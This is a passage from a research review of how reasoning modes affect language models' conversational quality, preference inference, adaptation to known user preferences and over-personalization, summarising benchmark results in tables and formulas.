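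$$\frac{60\times 5+36\times 4+4\times 3}{100}=4.56$$

The large model appears to lose 0.34 points, although reasoning improved more of its replies than it spoiled. If $u$ is the share of replies that improve, $d$ the share that get worse and $c$ the share that already have top marks, the average changes by

$$\Delta=u(1-c)-d$$

when each change is worth one point and top replies are as likely to improve as the others. With the numbers above, the score falls whenever more than a third of the replies start with top marks.

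The ceiling hides improvements, so it can explain why the larger models gained so little, but it doesn't explain why two of them got worse and the largest did not. The 36 replies that fell from 5 to 4 did get worse. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the share of the 27B model's messages that passed every rhythm check fell from 93.6% to 87.6%. The 397B model started nearer the ceiling, at 96.8%, and ended at 97.1%.

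*SyntaxBench* (2026) shows similar differences on simple tasks involving the characters in a text. On tasks where models already scored near the maximum, Gemma-4-31B did equally well with reasoning on or off, but Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning on, at least when the prompt contained one example.

Comparing two replies directly avoids the ceiling, because people can still prefer one excellent reply to another. The pairwise results for large or commercial models, including Grok's small lead with reasoning in public votes, slightly favour reasoning. But they measure general preference, so a reply can win on content even if it sounds less natural.

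### Judging when to act

Much of the apparent support for a size effect comes from tasks other than conversation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation. A humidifier, for example, is a good idea in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room. Each question had a score, $\Delta U$, for how much closer the tool would bring things to normal, with harmful actions below zero. The researchers then fitted

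$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\Delta U-\tau)}}$$

to each model's answers. The slope $a$ is the model's sensitivity, or how well it separates good actions from bad ones. The criterion $\tau$ is the score at which it says yes half the time, so a high value means a reluctant model.

Reasoning significantly raised sensitivity in all four of the models with 4B parameters or fewer that gave usable results, and in none of the six larger ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, sensitivity ($a$) rose from 0.04 to 0.42. If $\tau$ were zero, the model without reasoning would say yes to 52% of actions scored +2 and 48% of those scored −2, which is close to guessing. With reasoning, it would say yes to 70% and 30%. In several larger models, reasoning lowered the criterion instead. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, became more likely to say yes but no better at distinguishing actions that warranted a yes from those that didn't.

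This is the clearest evidence that size matters, and the smaller model having more room to improve doesn't fully explain it. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B had about the same sensitivity (0.56) as Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B (both 0.57), yet with reasoning its sensitivity rose by 0.10 while theirs fell slightly. The larger models also had room to improve, since Qwen3-8B's sensitivity more than doubled, to 1.09, when Dong and colleagues trained it on the right answers.

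The dividing line at 4B is somewhat uncertain. Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.09 was not significant, and three models of 2B or less were excluded because their answers gave no usable fit in at least one mode. One-word answers, such as the one about a humidifier, also can't show whether a model's replies sound stilted. The result might bear on whether an assistant knows when to offer advice, but nobody has tested this.

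### Keeping preferences consistent

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' choices are consistent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. For example, a model that prefers saving ten lives to some alternative should also prefer saving twenty to that alternative. For each statement and alternative, the model passed if its chance of choosing the statement never fell as the versions became more desirable.

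| Model | Passed, off → on | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 4.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | −8.8 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model, Nano, gained the most. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning partly compensates for limited capacity. Nano also started with the lowest score, which left it the most room to improve, and Nano and Mini both closed 44% of the gap to a perfect score. The full-size model started lower than Mini but closed only 29% of its gap, so starting scores do not fully explain the differences.

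They account for even less when the results are sorted by topic. With reasoning, the full-size model improved most on topics where it was already fairly consistent. Its pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

A model can also pass this test by always rejecting a statement, however good the version, because its chance of choosing the statement never falls. With reasoning on, all three GPT-5.4 models passed more often but showed a detectable upward trend in fewer cases. In Nano, the share with a trend dropped from 86.1% to 76.8%. Some of the gain may therefore come from models no longer responding to the differences between versions. Even genuine consistency is no evidence of how natural a reply sounds, so we can learn little about chat from these results.

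### Smaller models that lose more

Instruction following gives the opposite pattern in the Qwen3 family. Senthil Kumar found the largest loss in the smallest model:

| Model | Prompts passed, off → on | Fixed by reasoning | Broken by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% → 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% → 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% → 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% → 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
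| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% → 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Losses shrink steadily with model size up to 14B, then grow again at 32B. The difference between the 14B and 32B models is only about nine prompts out of 541, so it is weak evidence for any theory. But the 1.7B model started with the lowest score and still lost the most, which is hard to reconcile with the ceiling explanation or the idea that small models have more to gain.

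The smallest model's loss may be related to answer length. With reasoning on, its answers grew by an average of 67 words, compared with 11 to 34 words for the other models, and a longer answer has more chances to break a rule. Longer answers could also hurt a small assistant in casual conversation.

Reasoning mostly helped Tencent's Hunyuan models, which were tested in the same way. It raised the pass rate by 1.7 points at 1.8B and 3.3 points at 4B, and left it unchanged at 7B. At 4B, reasoning helped Hunyuan but hurt Qwen3. The effects on these two models differed by 5.7 points, more than the effects on any two sizes within either family.

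The kind of instruction also mattered more than size. In all four Hunyuan models, reasoning helped with instructions that required counting or organising the whole answer and hurt with those that required an exact form. Hunyuan-1.8B gained 20.1 points on the first kind and lost 9.6 on the second. The Qwen3 models showed the same split with smaller gains. Reasoning might similarly help a chat model plan a difficult explanation but make its reply to a simple thank-you worse.

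Results from other tasks are mixed. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that summaries by small reasoning models covered as much as those by large models without reasoning, and were more concise. However, the study compared different models, and summarising a conversation is different from taking part in one. On medical questions, larger models benefited more. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports that a prompt to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 6.9 points in Gemma-3 1B and 3.9 points in the 4B version, but raised it by 3.1 points in the 27B version. The paper's explanation is that a model must be large enough to reason coherently before reasoning can help.

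Reasoning also gives small models no consistent advantage in understanding what people mean. Kou and colleagues tested models on words that form a scale, as when "warm" suggests "not hot". Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less likely to draw the everyday inference, by 7.7 points, but made the 8B and 32B versions more likely to, by 5.5 and 4.0 points. In *PerSo* (2026), reasoning could help or hurt models of the same size, depending on whether they were judging emotions, beliefs, intentions or behaviour.

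### Size and training change together

Developers often train small and large models differently, even when they release them as one family. According to Adhinarta and colleagues, every Qwen3 model up to 14B learned both modes by imitation. The 32B model, which breaks the trend, is therefore the only one of the five models in Senthil Kumar's results that learned them directly. Its larger loss could come from its size, its training or chance.

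It is also unclear whether size or training explains the GPT-5.4 results. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that Mini is more consistent than the full-size model because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025), however, notes that small models often struggle to absorb the depth of reasoning of the large models that teach them. To separate size from training, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model in the same way and have people compare their replies in ordinary conversation with reasoning on and off.

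## When reasoning helps infer what a user prefers

Two users can send an assistant the same message but want different replies, and neither may explain what they want. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collects people's unspoken thoughts during conversations with AI, gives two reasons. People put little effort into their messages, and they word them to be polite and get a result. They leave out much of why they asked and how they felt about the last reply.

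Serving a particular user involves two tasks. Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they have said or done before. Adaptation means fitting a reply to a user preference already available to the model, perhaps from a saved profile. Reasoning models have often done better at preference inference but have shown little advantage in adaptation. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different models.

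### One request, two tasks

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who uses an assistant to revise papers with two collaborators. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, because of past disagreements, but embraces computational methods when working with Dr. Park, who argued for them.

Suppose the researcher asks for help with a new paper with Dr. Chen and doesn't mention methods. If the assistant has only a record of eight earlier conversations, it has several steps to work through:

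1. Notice that Dr. Chen's involvement matters.
2. Find the earlier conversations about papers with Dr. Chen.
3. Set aside the ones about Dr. Park, which point the other way.
4. Work out what the researcher's complaints had in common. "Can we open with something more established?" and "This part will start an argument" might both be objections to a computational model.
5. Check whether the preference changed in a later conversation.

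Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. A model that replies directly has to work out all of them before it chooses an approach, while a model that reasons first can write down each finding and use it in the next step.

If the assistant has a user profile that includes "For papers with Dr. Chen, emphasise classical methods," the model can follow that sentence like any other instruction and may need no reasoning at all. A long profile can still lead to over-personalization, in which a model applies a preference where it doesn't belong, but the difficulty then is choosing among known preferences rather than discovering them.

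### Finding a preference in past conversations

Kim and colleagues built 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. A language model played the user and gave feedback that hinted at the user's preference. The tested models had to name the preference behind the new request. GPT-4o split the true preference and the model's answer into short checklists and compared them.

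Precision is the share of the model's answer that is right, and recall is the share of the true preference that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the true preference has two parts and the model lists four, only one of which is correct, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by listing every preference a user might have.

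The researchers also had the models write replies, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 for how well they satisfied the preference. These are the results for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Reasons first | F1, full history | F1, relevant conversations only | Reply, full history | Reply, preference given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
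| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 47.6 | 71.0 | 5.78 | 9.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 44.4 | 66.8 | 6.54 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4o | No | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 39.5 | 57.1 | 6.76 | 9.72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 | 8.84 |

With the full history, no model reached an F1 of 60%. Two reasoning models came first and second, and Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps. The rest of the ranking gives weaker support, since R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by only 0.1 points and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. These comparisons are all between different models, which are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without reasoning, but the researchers tested it only with reasoning on.

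The results are more informative when split by kind of history. In a third of the histories, the user had changed their mind, so the conversations that revealed the current preference tended to come last. Most models did best on these, apparently because they give more weight to recent conversations. Of the ten models, only R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the preference had stayed the same. R1 beat GPT-4o by 9.7 points on those histories and by 10.2 on histories that also contained an opposite preference for another context, but trailed it by 1.0 when the user had changed their mind. Reasoning may have helped R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet use evidence from earlier conversations, though the other two reasoning models showed no such pattern.

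R1 and Llama 3.1 405B also failed differently. Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from each. Half of Llama's failures were shallow guesses from the request alone, compared with 10% of R1's. In 86% of its failures, R1 tried to use the conversation history but drew on the wrong conversations.

Writing a summary first seems to help even without a reasoning model. When the researchers had each model summarise the eight conversations before inferring the preference, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 43.0 to 45.9 and the small Mistral 7B's rose from 28.6 to 41.8. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost one to three points. The summaries may provide some of the same benefit as extended reasoning but leave out details that a stronger model could have used.

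### Clues in everyday tasks

Users also reveal preferences when they aren't giving feedback. For example, someone who asks an assistant to polish an email may disclose what they like to eat. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated conversations of this kind for 1,000 fictional users with more than 20,000 preferences in total. A model read up to 128,000 tokens of conversation and then chose among four reasonable replies, only one of which suited the user. In another version of the test, it wrote its own reply.

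The reasoning models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini did best of the six OpenAI models in the test. This result again comes from comparing different models, and the task was hard for all six. GPT-5-Chat, for instance, chose the right reply 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the difficulty is in reasoning, not in handling long texts, because cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference. In CUPID, however, F1 rose by about 20 to 30 points when the models saw only the relevant conversations. These results seem to conflict, but the two experiments removed different material. Jiang and colleagues removed conversations about mathematics and debugging, which a model can easily ignore, while CUPID removed the same user's other preferences, which are much easier to mistake for the right one.

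Accuracy also depended on whether a preference fit a stereotype of the user. Across all the models, it was 48.9% for preferences that did, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. For example, a model may recommend a string quartet to a retired accountant who mentioned a heavy metal festival in an email. When a preference belonged to someone else, as when a user pastes in a friend's message, models were right 17.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for users' own preferences. These averages don't show whether reasoning models relied less on stereotypes.

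Training a model to reason about users may help more than reasoning in general. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 18,000 questions about other fictional users, using GRPO with reasoning on. It reached 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, well above GPT-5-Chat. However, only the Qwen3 model had been trained on this kind of question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

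A second version did slightly better, at 55.2%, without rereading the history for each request. It read the conversations in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and kept a running note about the user:

$$M_i=f_\theta(C_i,\,M_{i-1})$$

Here $C_i$ is the current chunk, $M_{i-1}$ is the note so far and $f_\theta$ is the model, which writes the new note $M_i$. Each note could hold 2,048 tokens, and the model answered from the final note. An assistant built this way infers most of the user's preferences before the user asks anything, so answering a later request is closer to adapting a response to known preferences. Users can also read the note and correct it.

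### Predicting one person's answers

Fewer studies compare the same model with and without reasoning on inferring preferences. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made Gemma much better at labelling users' latent intent. In UniDial-EvalKit's tests on the original PersonaMem, which mostly contains preferences that users state openly, reasoning helped Qwen but hardly changed Gemma's score.

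Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open models the survey answers of 500 people in Germany and had the models predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Only the Gemma 4 results are strictly a same-model comparison, with and without an instruction to reason in the prompt. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, the researchers used the developers' separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

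The researchers measured accuracy, which gives credit for near misses, and correlation, which shows whether the predictions put people in the right order on each question. Accuracy alone can mislead. When Qwen 3 had no information about the individuals, its accuracy was still about 65% because it gave common answers, but its correlation was zero because it predicted the same answer for everyone.

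Reasoning barely changed accuracy. It raised the correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and both gains were statistically significant. For Ministral 3 the correlation fell by 0.015, which was not a significant change. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that reasoning lets a model weigh conflicting clues about a person, which sharpens the differences between individuals without making the average prediction more accurate. A personal assistant needs to tell people apart, but the gains were small and the models took 3 to 21 times as long with reasoning. Preferences were also a small part of the test. Only seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, and most of the rest covered matters such as work, housing and migration.

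### Fitting a reply to a known preference

The last column of the CUPID results gives the models' scores when they were told the preference instead of having to infer it. Nine of the ten scored above 8.5 out of 10, and R1's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 1.22 points to 0.46. The three highest scores still belonged to reasoning models, so reasoning may also help slightly with adapting to a known preference, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences.

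*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) tested adaptation on a larger scale. Each of its 8,298 cases gave a model a user profile, a question and two replies, and the model had to pick the reply that suited the user better. Nine human evaluators provided the right answers. Seven commercial reasoning models scored between 79.0% and 79.9%, while the best chat model, GPT-4.1, scored 80.0%.

These comparisons are between different models, but some of the pairs are closely related. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.4% and DeepSeek-V3 78.9%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that learned to reason from R1's output, scored 77.7%, and the ordinary chat model of the same size scored 77.6%. At 14B, the scores were 76.1% and 76.0%. The reasoning model therefore led by at most 0.5 percentage points in these pairs. However, the models were choosing between finished replies, so the test could miss an advantage or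 a fault that appears only when a model writes its own.

Tao and colleagues also replaced the profile with fragments retrieved from the user's past. The models then did about as well as with no information about the user, and clearly worse than with the profile. One user, from Northeast China, asked what to eat after skiing. The software retrieved notes on a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user came from. That mattered for advice about regional food and cold weather, and reasoning can't recover information the model never received.

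### Three faults and a remedy

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Meets Personalization*, used tasks that fall between inference and adaptation. A model received up to four items from a user's history, such as past product reviews, but no finished profile. It then had to predict something about the user or write in a way that matched them. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version of Llama that had learned to reason from R1's output, and later added a remedy called Reinforced Reasoning for Personalization (R2P). With four items of history, the results were:

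| Task | Ordinary Llama | Reasoning Llama | Reasoning Llama with R2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 76.0% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Categorising news (accuracy) | 79.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 45.5% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Predicting a rating (average error) | 0.280 | 0.325 | 0.257 |
| Writing a headline (word overlap) | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Writing a paper's title (word overlap) | 0.304 | 0.413 | 0.429 |

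The reasoning model did worse than the ordinary model on every task except writing titles. Its advantage there may have little to do with personalization, because the ordinary model's answers averaged 94 tokens, far too long for a title. When the models had only one item of the user's history, the results were mixed.

In the same comparison within the Qwen family, the reasoning model did better on most tasks only at the larger sizes, contrary to the claim that reasoning mainly helps small models. At 1.5B and 7B, the ordinary model did better on six of seven tasks. At 14B and 32B, the reasoning model did better on five of seven, though some of the differences at 14B were tiny. Both the Llama and the Qwen results come from comparing different models.

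Luo and colleagues diagnose three faults in the reasoning models:

- **Undirected exploration.** The model proposes an idea, drops it and starts again without considering what this user would want. The researchers counted 15.9 signs of backtracking per 1,000 words of reasoning, although their list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however".
- **Answers in the wrong format.** After four items of history, 33.8% of the reasoning Llama's answers to the classification and rating tasks were not valid labels, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary Llama. A 14B Qwen reasoning model had a rate of only 3.9%.
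- **Neglect of the user's history.** In 97.4% of cases, the reasoning never mentioned the user's profile or intentions, even though the prompt contained items from the user's past.

The third fault is the most relevant to chat. A person can still understand an answer in the wrong format, but a reply that ignores the user's history is no more personal than one from a model that has no access to that history.

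R2P changes the prompts but not the model's weights. A template directs the model to analyse the request, build a profile of the user from the history, and then answer. When the reasoning ends, a checklist shows whether the model skipped a step. If it did, the software adds a sentence such as "Wait, let me analyze the user profile" and the model continues from there. The model produces two candidate answers this way and sees both before it writes a third.

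R2P improved the reasoning Llama on all six tasks in the table, but that model still trailed the ordinary Llama on four. With one item of history, R2P lowered the film tagging score from 33.2% to 28.2%. It is also unclear whether R2P made the model take more account of the user. In a rerun with the template and checklist, 79.3% of the reasoning still had no mention of the user's profile or intentions. Either the model can use someone's history without mentioning it in its reasoning, or part of the gain came from tidier answers.

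The template and checklist helped a 14B Qwen reasoning model on six of seven tasks, but had mixed effects on a 7B model. The size of some gains is uncertain. Luo and colleagues say they took the starting scores from their earlier tests, but the 7B model's citation accuracy is 72.3% in those tests and 67.5% in the later comparison, so its final score of 74.7% could be a gain of either 2.4 or 7.2 points.

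### Whether ambiguity makes the difference

*PerSo* offers a possible condition: reasoning helps when a text is ambiguous, and adds little or does harm when the point is explicit. Its questions come from 200 threads on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model read the original post and one response, then predicted the belief, emotion and intention in the poster's next message, with four options for each. In a separate task, it judged which of two responses had changed the poster's mind. Three Qwen3.5 models took the tests with reasoning off and on, which makes this a same-model comparison:

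| What the model judged | 4B, off → on | 35B, off → on | 397B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25.25% → 25.0% | 35.75% → 41.25% | 41.0% → 48.75% |
| Belief | 66.0% → 63.5% | 71.75% → 69.75% | 80.5% → 79.0% |
| Intention | 60.75% → 60.5% | 73.75% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 74.5% |
| More persuasive response | 64.0% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 73.0% | 76.0% → 73.0% |

The emotion scores of the two larger models fit the condition. Three annotators who could see the poster's next message answered the same kind of question, and they agreed least about emotion (kappa of 0.62) and most about belief (0.91). The losses on belief also fit, but they are only six to ten questions out of 400 in each model and could be noise.

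The results for intention don't fit the proposed condition. The annotators' agreement on intention was in between, at 0.71, so the effect of reasoning should have been in between too. Instead, the 35B model lost 7.25 points, more than any model lost on belief, and the other two hardly changed. Also, unlike the annotators, the models had to predict the poster's next message without seeing it, so a belief that is explicit in that message may not be explicit in anything they read. The experiment didn't vary the ambiguity of the text, so the proposed condition remains a guess.

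The amount of evidence to combine may matter more than ambiguity. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave models anything from basic demographic facts to more than 700 survey answers about each person. With the demographic facts alone, reasoning raised Qwen 3's correlation by an average of about 0.03 and slightly lowered Gemma 4's. When the models also had survey answers, the average gains were about 0.08 for Qwen 3 and 0.05 for Gemma 4. We would expect this if reasoning helps a model combine separate pieces of evidence, though the gains didn't grow with every addition and Ministral 3 showed no such pattern.

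## When reasoning helps decide which preferences matter to a request

Suppose a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat asks an assistant to write to a court clerk for more time to file a document. The assistant has both preferences in memory, so it doesn't need to infer them, but using them in the letter would be over-personalization. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to test preference selection, or deciding which known preferences to apply to a request.

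Free-form reasoning has not reliably helped models select the preferences that matter to a request, and it has made some models over-personalize more. Models do better when they follow a procedure that requires them to judge each preference before they write.

### Labels and weights

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, describe the task as a request $q$ and a set of known preferences $P=\{p_1,\dots,p_k\}$. Each preference has a correct label for that request:

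$$g_i\in\{\text{apply},\ \text{suppress}\}$$

The model can produce its own labels, a reply, or both. A perfect reply reflects every preference labelled "apply" and none labelled "suppress".

Two labels can't express how much a preference matters. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, begin with a long list of attributes a reply might have, such as empathy or technical jargon, and assume that only a small set $F$ of them matters to a given task. Each relevant attribute has a value $v_j$, which is what the user wants, and a weight $w_j$, which is how much the user cares. The weights add up to 1. A reply $r$ gets a grade $s_j$ of up to 5 on each attribute, and its overall score is

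$$\text{PrefAlign}(r)=\sum_{j\in F} w_j\,s_j(r,v_j)$$

A user's preferences and their weights can change with the situation. A student revising for a medical exam may want precise terminology, but the same person facing an emergency may want plain words and reassurance. If empathy has a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3 in the emergency, a reply graded 2 for empathy and 5 for plain language scores 2.9, while one graded 5 for empathy and 3 for plain language scores 4.4.

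The sum covers only relevant attributes, so it doesn't directly penalize a reply for using an irrelevant one. Li and colleagues say they do not study over-personalization, so the apply and suppress labels are still necessary.

### Where selection goes wrong

Jang and colleagues divide selection into three stages and test each one separately:

| Stage | What a failure means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
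| Knowledge | The model's internal state does not show whether the preference applies | Trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the correct label from the internal state |
| Decision | The model gives the wrong label, although its internal state contains the right one | Asked for labels alone, then for labels and a reply together |
| Generation | The model gives the right label, but its reply contradicts it | Compared each label with the reply that followed |

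The cases come from two sets, BenchPreS and RPEval. BenchPreS combines 10 fictional users with 39 formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax agent. RPEval, from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), consists of everyday requests. Some of its preferences are stated outright, and others are only implied by earlier conversations.

Models could often judge a preference correctly and still misuse it. With reasoning off, Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should have suppressed. But when it wrote the messages without giving labels, an LLM judge scored them 9.44 out of 10 for leakage, or how strongly they reflected those preferences.

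The models seem to fail despite having the information to distinguish the two kinds of preference. While the models were preparing to reply, the probes separated the two kinds well, scoring 0.8 to 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, a probe can only show that the information is present, and its confidence did not reliably predict whether the model would behave correctly.

To separate the other two stages, Jang and colleagues had four models label the preferences and then write the reply in a single answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models followed wrong labels more often than they ignored right ones. The labels were also worse than when the models only had to give labels. On BenchPreS, the small Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only gave labels, but 19% when it also had to write the message.

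Newer models show a similar gap between choosing a reply and writing one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference suits one but not the other. In one pair, a user who thinks only mouth-numbing food is worth ordering asks what to get at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in the first situation and sharing a bowl in the second with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, its choices suited both situations in 66.4% of pairs. When it wrote its own replies, they suited both situations in 9.3% of pairs and used the preference both times in 88.7%. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues excluded written replies that hedged between options, but the difference is very large.

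### A push towards applying

Jang and colleagues found that merely telling a model it will have to write a personalised reply makes it more likely to label a preference "apply". They call this generation-induced apply bias. To measure it, they read the probabilities the model gives to the two labels and calculate

$$s_i=\log p(\text{apply})-\log p(\text{suppress})$$

A positive score favours applying the preference. The experiment compared three prompts. One asked only for labels, another asked for labels followed by the fixed sentence "Task completed.", and the third asked for labels followed by a personalised reply. The score was taken before the model wrote any reply, so only the instructions could affect it.

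The bias is the average rise in the score between the first prompt and the third, giving equal weight to preferences that belong and preferences that don't:

$$B=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A^{\text{reply}}-\mu_A^{\text{labels}})+(\mu_S^{\text{reply}}-\mu_S^{\text{labels}})\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the mean score of the preferences the model should apply and $\mu_S$ the mean score of those it should suppress. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, $B$ was 3.03. Suppose the user's preference for jokes starts with a score of −2, which gives "apply" a probability of 12%. Adding 3.03 raises the score to 1.03 and the probability to 74%, so the jokes go into the letter. Asking for the fixed sentence instead of a reply raised this model's scores by only 0.11.

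The bias was positive for every model and dataset. Suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones, and in 11 of 12 cases the models' ability to separate them changed by no more than the margin for noise. The models can still distinguish which preferences fit, but they have a lower threshold for applying one. Dong and colleagues drew the same distinction, between sensitivity and criterion, in their questions about tools.

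If that is right, subtracting the bias $B$ should correct the labels. Jang and colleagues estimated $B$ on some of the cases and subtracted it from the scores on the rest. Ministral-3-8B then suppressed 71% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences, up from 15%. Most other improvements were smaller, and Gemma's labels for the stated preferences in RPEval did not change.

The experiment is careful, but it applies only indirectly to ordinary chat, where an assistant normally replies without giving labels. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers another explanation, that models attend far more to retrieved memories than to the user's request, even after adjusting for length. Both explanations could be true. Attention measurements alone can't show that the extra attention causes the unsuitable replies.

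### What reasoning does to the bias

Jang and colleagues ran Gemma-4-31B with reasoning off and on, which gives a same-model comparison. The first two columns of results come from asking only for labels, and the last from asking only for a reply:

| Cases | Suitable preferences labelled correctly | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Leakage in replies (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | 88% → 96% | 99% → 97% | 9.44 → 9.57 |
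| RPEval, stated | 94% → 96% | 74% → 72% | 8.30 → 8.31 |
| RPEval, implied | 83% → 94% | 74% → 56% | 6.77 → 7.07 |

Reasoning made Gemma more likely to apply preferences of both kinds. Most of the changes were small, but the share of unsuitable implied preferences it applied rose from 26% to 44%. A model that reasons about an old conversation may find a connection to almost any request. Leakage hardly changed with reasoning, or when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high effort instead of low. Jang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning does not remove the bias.

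Yoon and colleagues found a clearer increase in over-personalization. They compared LG's K-EXAONE with its reasoning mode off and on, and the separate direct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B. In both families, reasoning raised the share of suitable preferences that the model applied, but also the share of unsuitable ones. The reasoning version of Qwen barely distinguished between the two, applying 84.6% of unsuitable preferences and 82.9% of suitable ones.

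Some of the reasoning reads like a compliance check. In one example, the message was formal, but the model lists a school newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker", and marks each as a requirement it has met. Yoon and colleagues suggest that reasoning models break a prompt into goals and carry them out, which would also explain why the same models scored higher on a test of instruction following.

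A change to the prompt reversed the result for Qwen. When Yoon and colleagues told it to include only suitable preferences and suppress any that would break the norms of the task, the reasoning version misapplied fewer preferences than the direct version and correctly applied more. Reasoning seems to have made the model follow its instructions more closely, as it understood them. The same prompt also cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplied preferences from 86.5% to 12.8%, but its use of suitable ones fell by 3.8 points.

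Comparisons between different models are less informative. In RPEval, GPT-5, which can reason, correctly ignored 12% of irrelevant preferences, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1, 38% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86% for people. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning mode, ignored only 6%.

Reasoning might also help a model find ways around a constraint. In PairPref, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it was among the options, but when it wrote its own reply, it began with "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop. Lu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning would produce more elaborate workarounds, but they haven't tested this.

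### Weighing what the user could have meant

What a user chooses to mention in a request is one clue to which preferences they have in mind. Feng, Gan and colleagues based a method called RP-Reasoner on this idea. It considers several possible intents and, for each one, how likely the user would have been to word the request that way. RPEval labels a preference "ignore" if it is irrelevant to the intent, "support" if it adds something useful to the reply, and "dominate" if it determines the reply.

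The method starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(i\mid q,m)\ \propto\ P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

where $i$ is a possible intent, $q$ is the request and $m$ is what the assistant remembers about the user. The last term, the prior, is how plausible the intent is for this user before the request arrives. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable this wording would be if that were the intent.

Take a vegetarian who likes Sichuan food and asks for "a dinner recipe for a guest". With invented numbers:

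| What the user might want | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vegetarian Sichuan dish | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 30% |
| A vegetarian dish that is not Sichuan | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 61% |
| Whatever the guest would like | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 8% |
| A Sichuan dish with meat | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1% |

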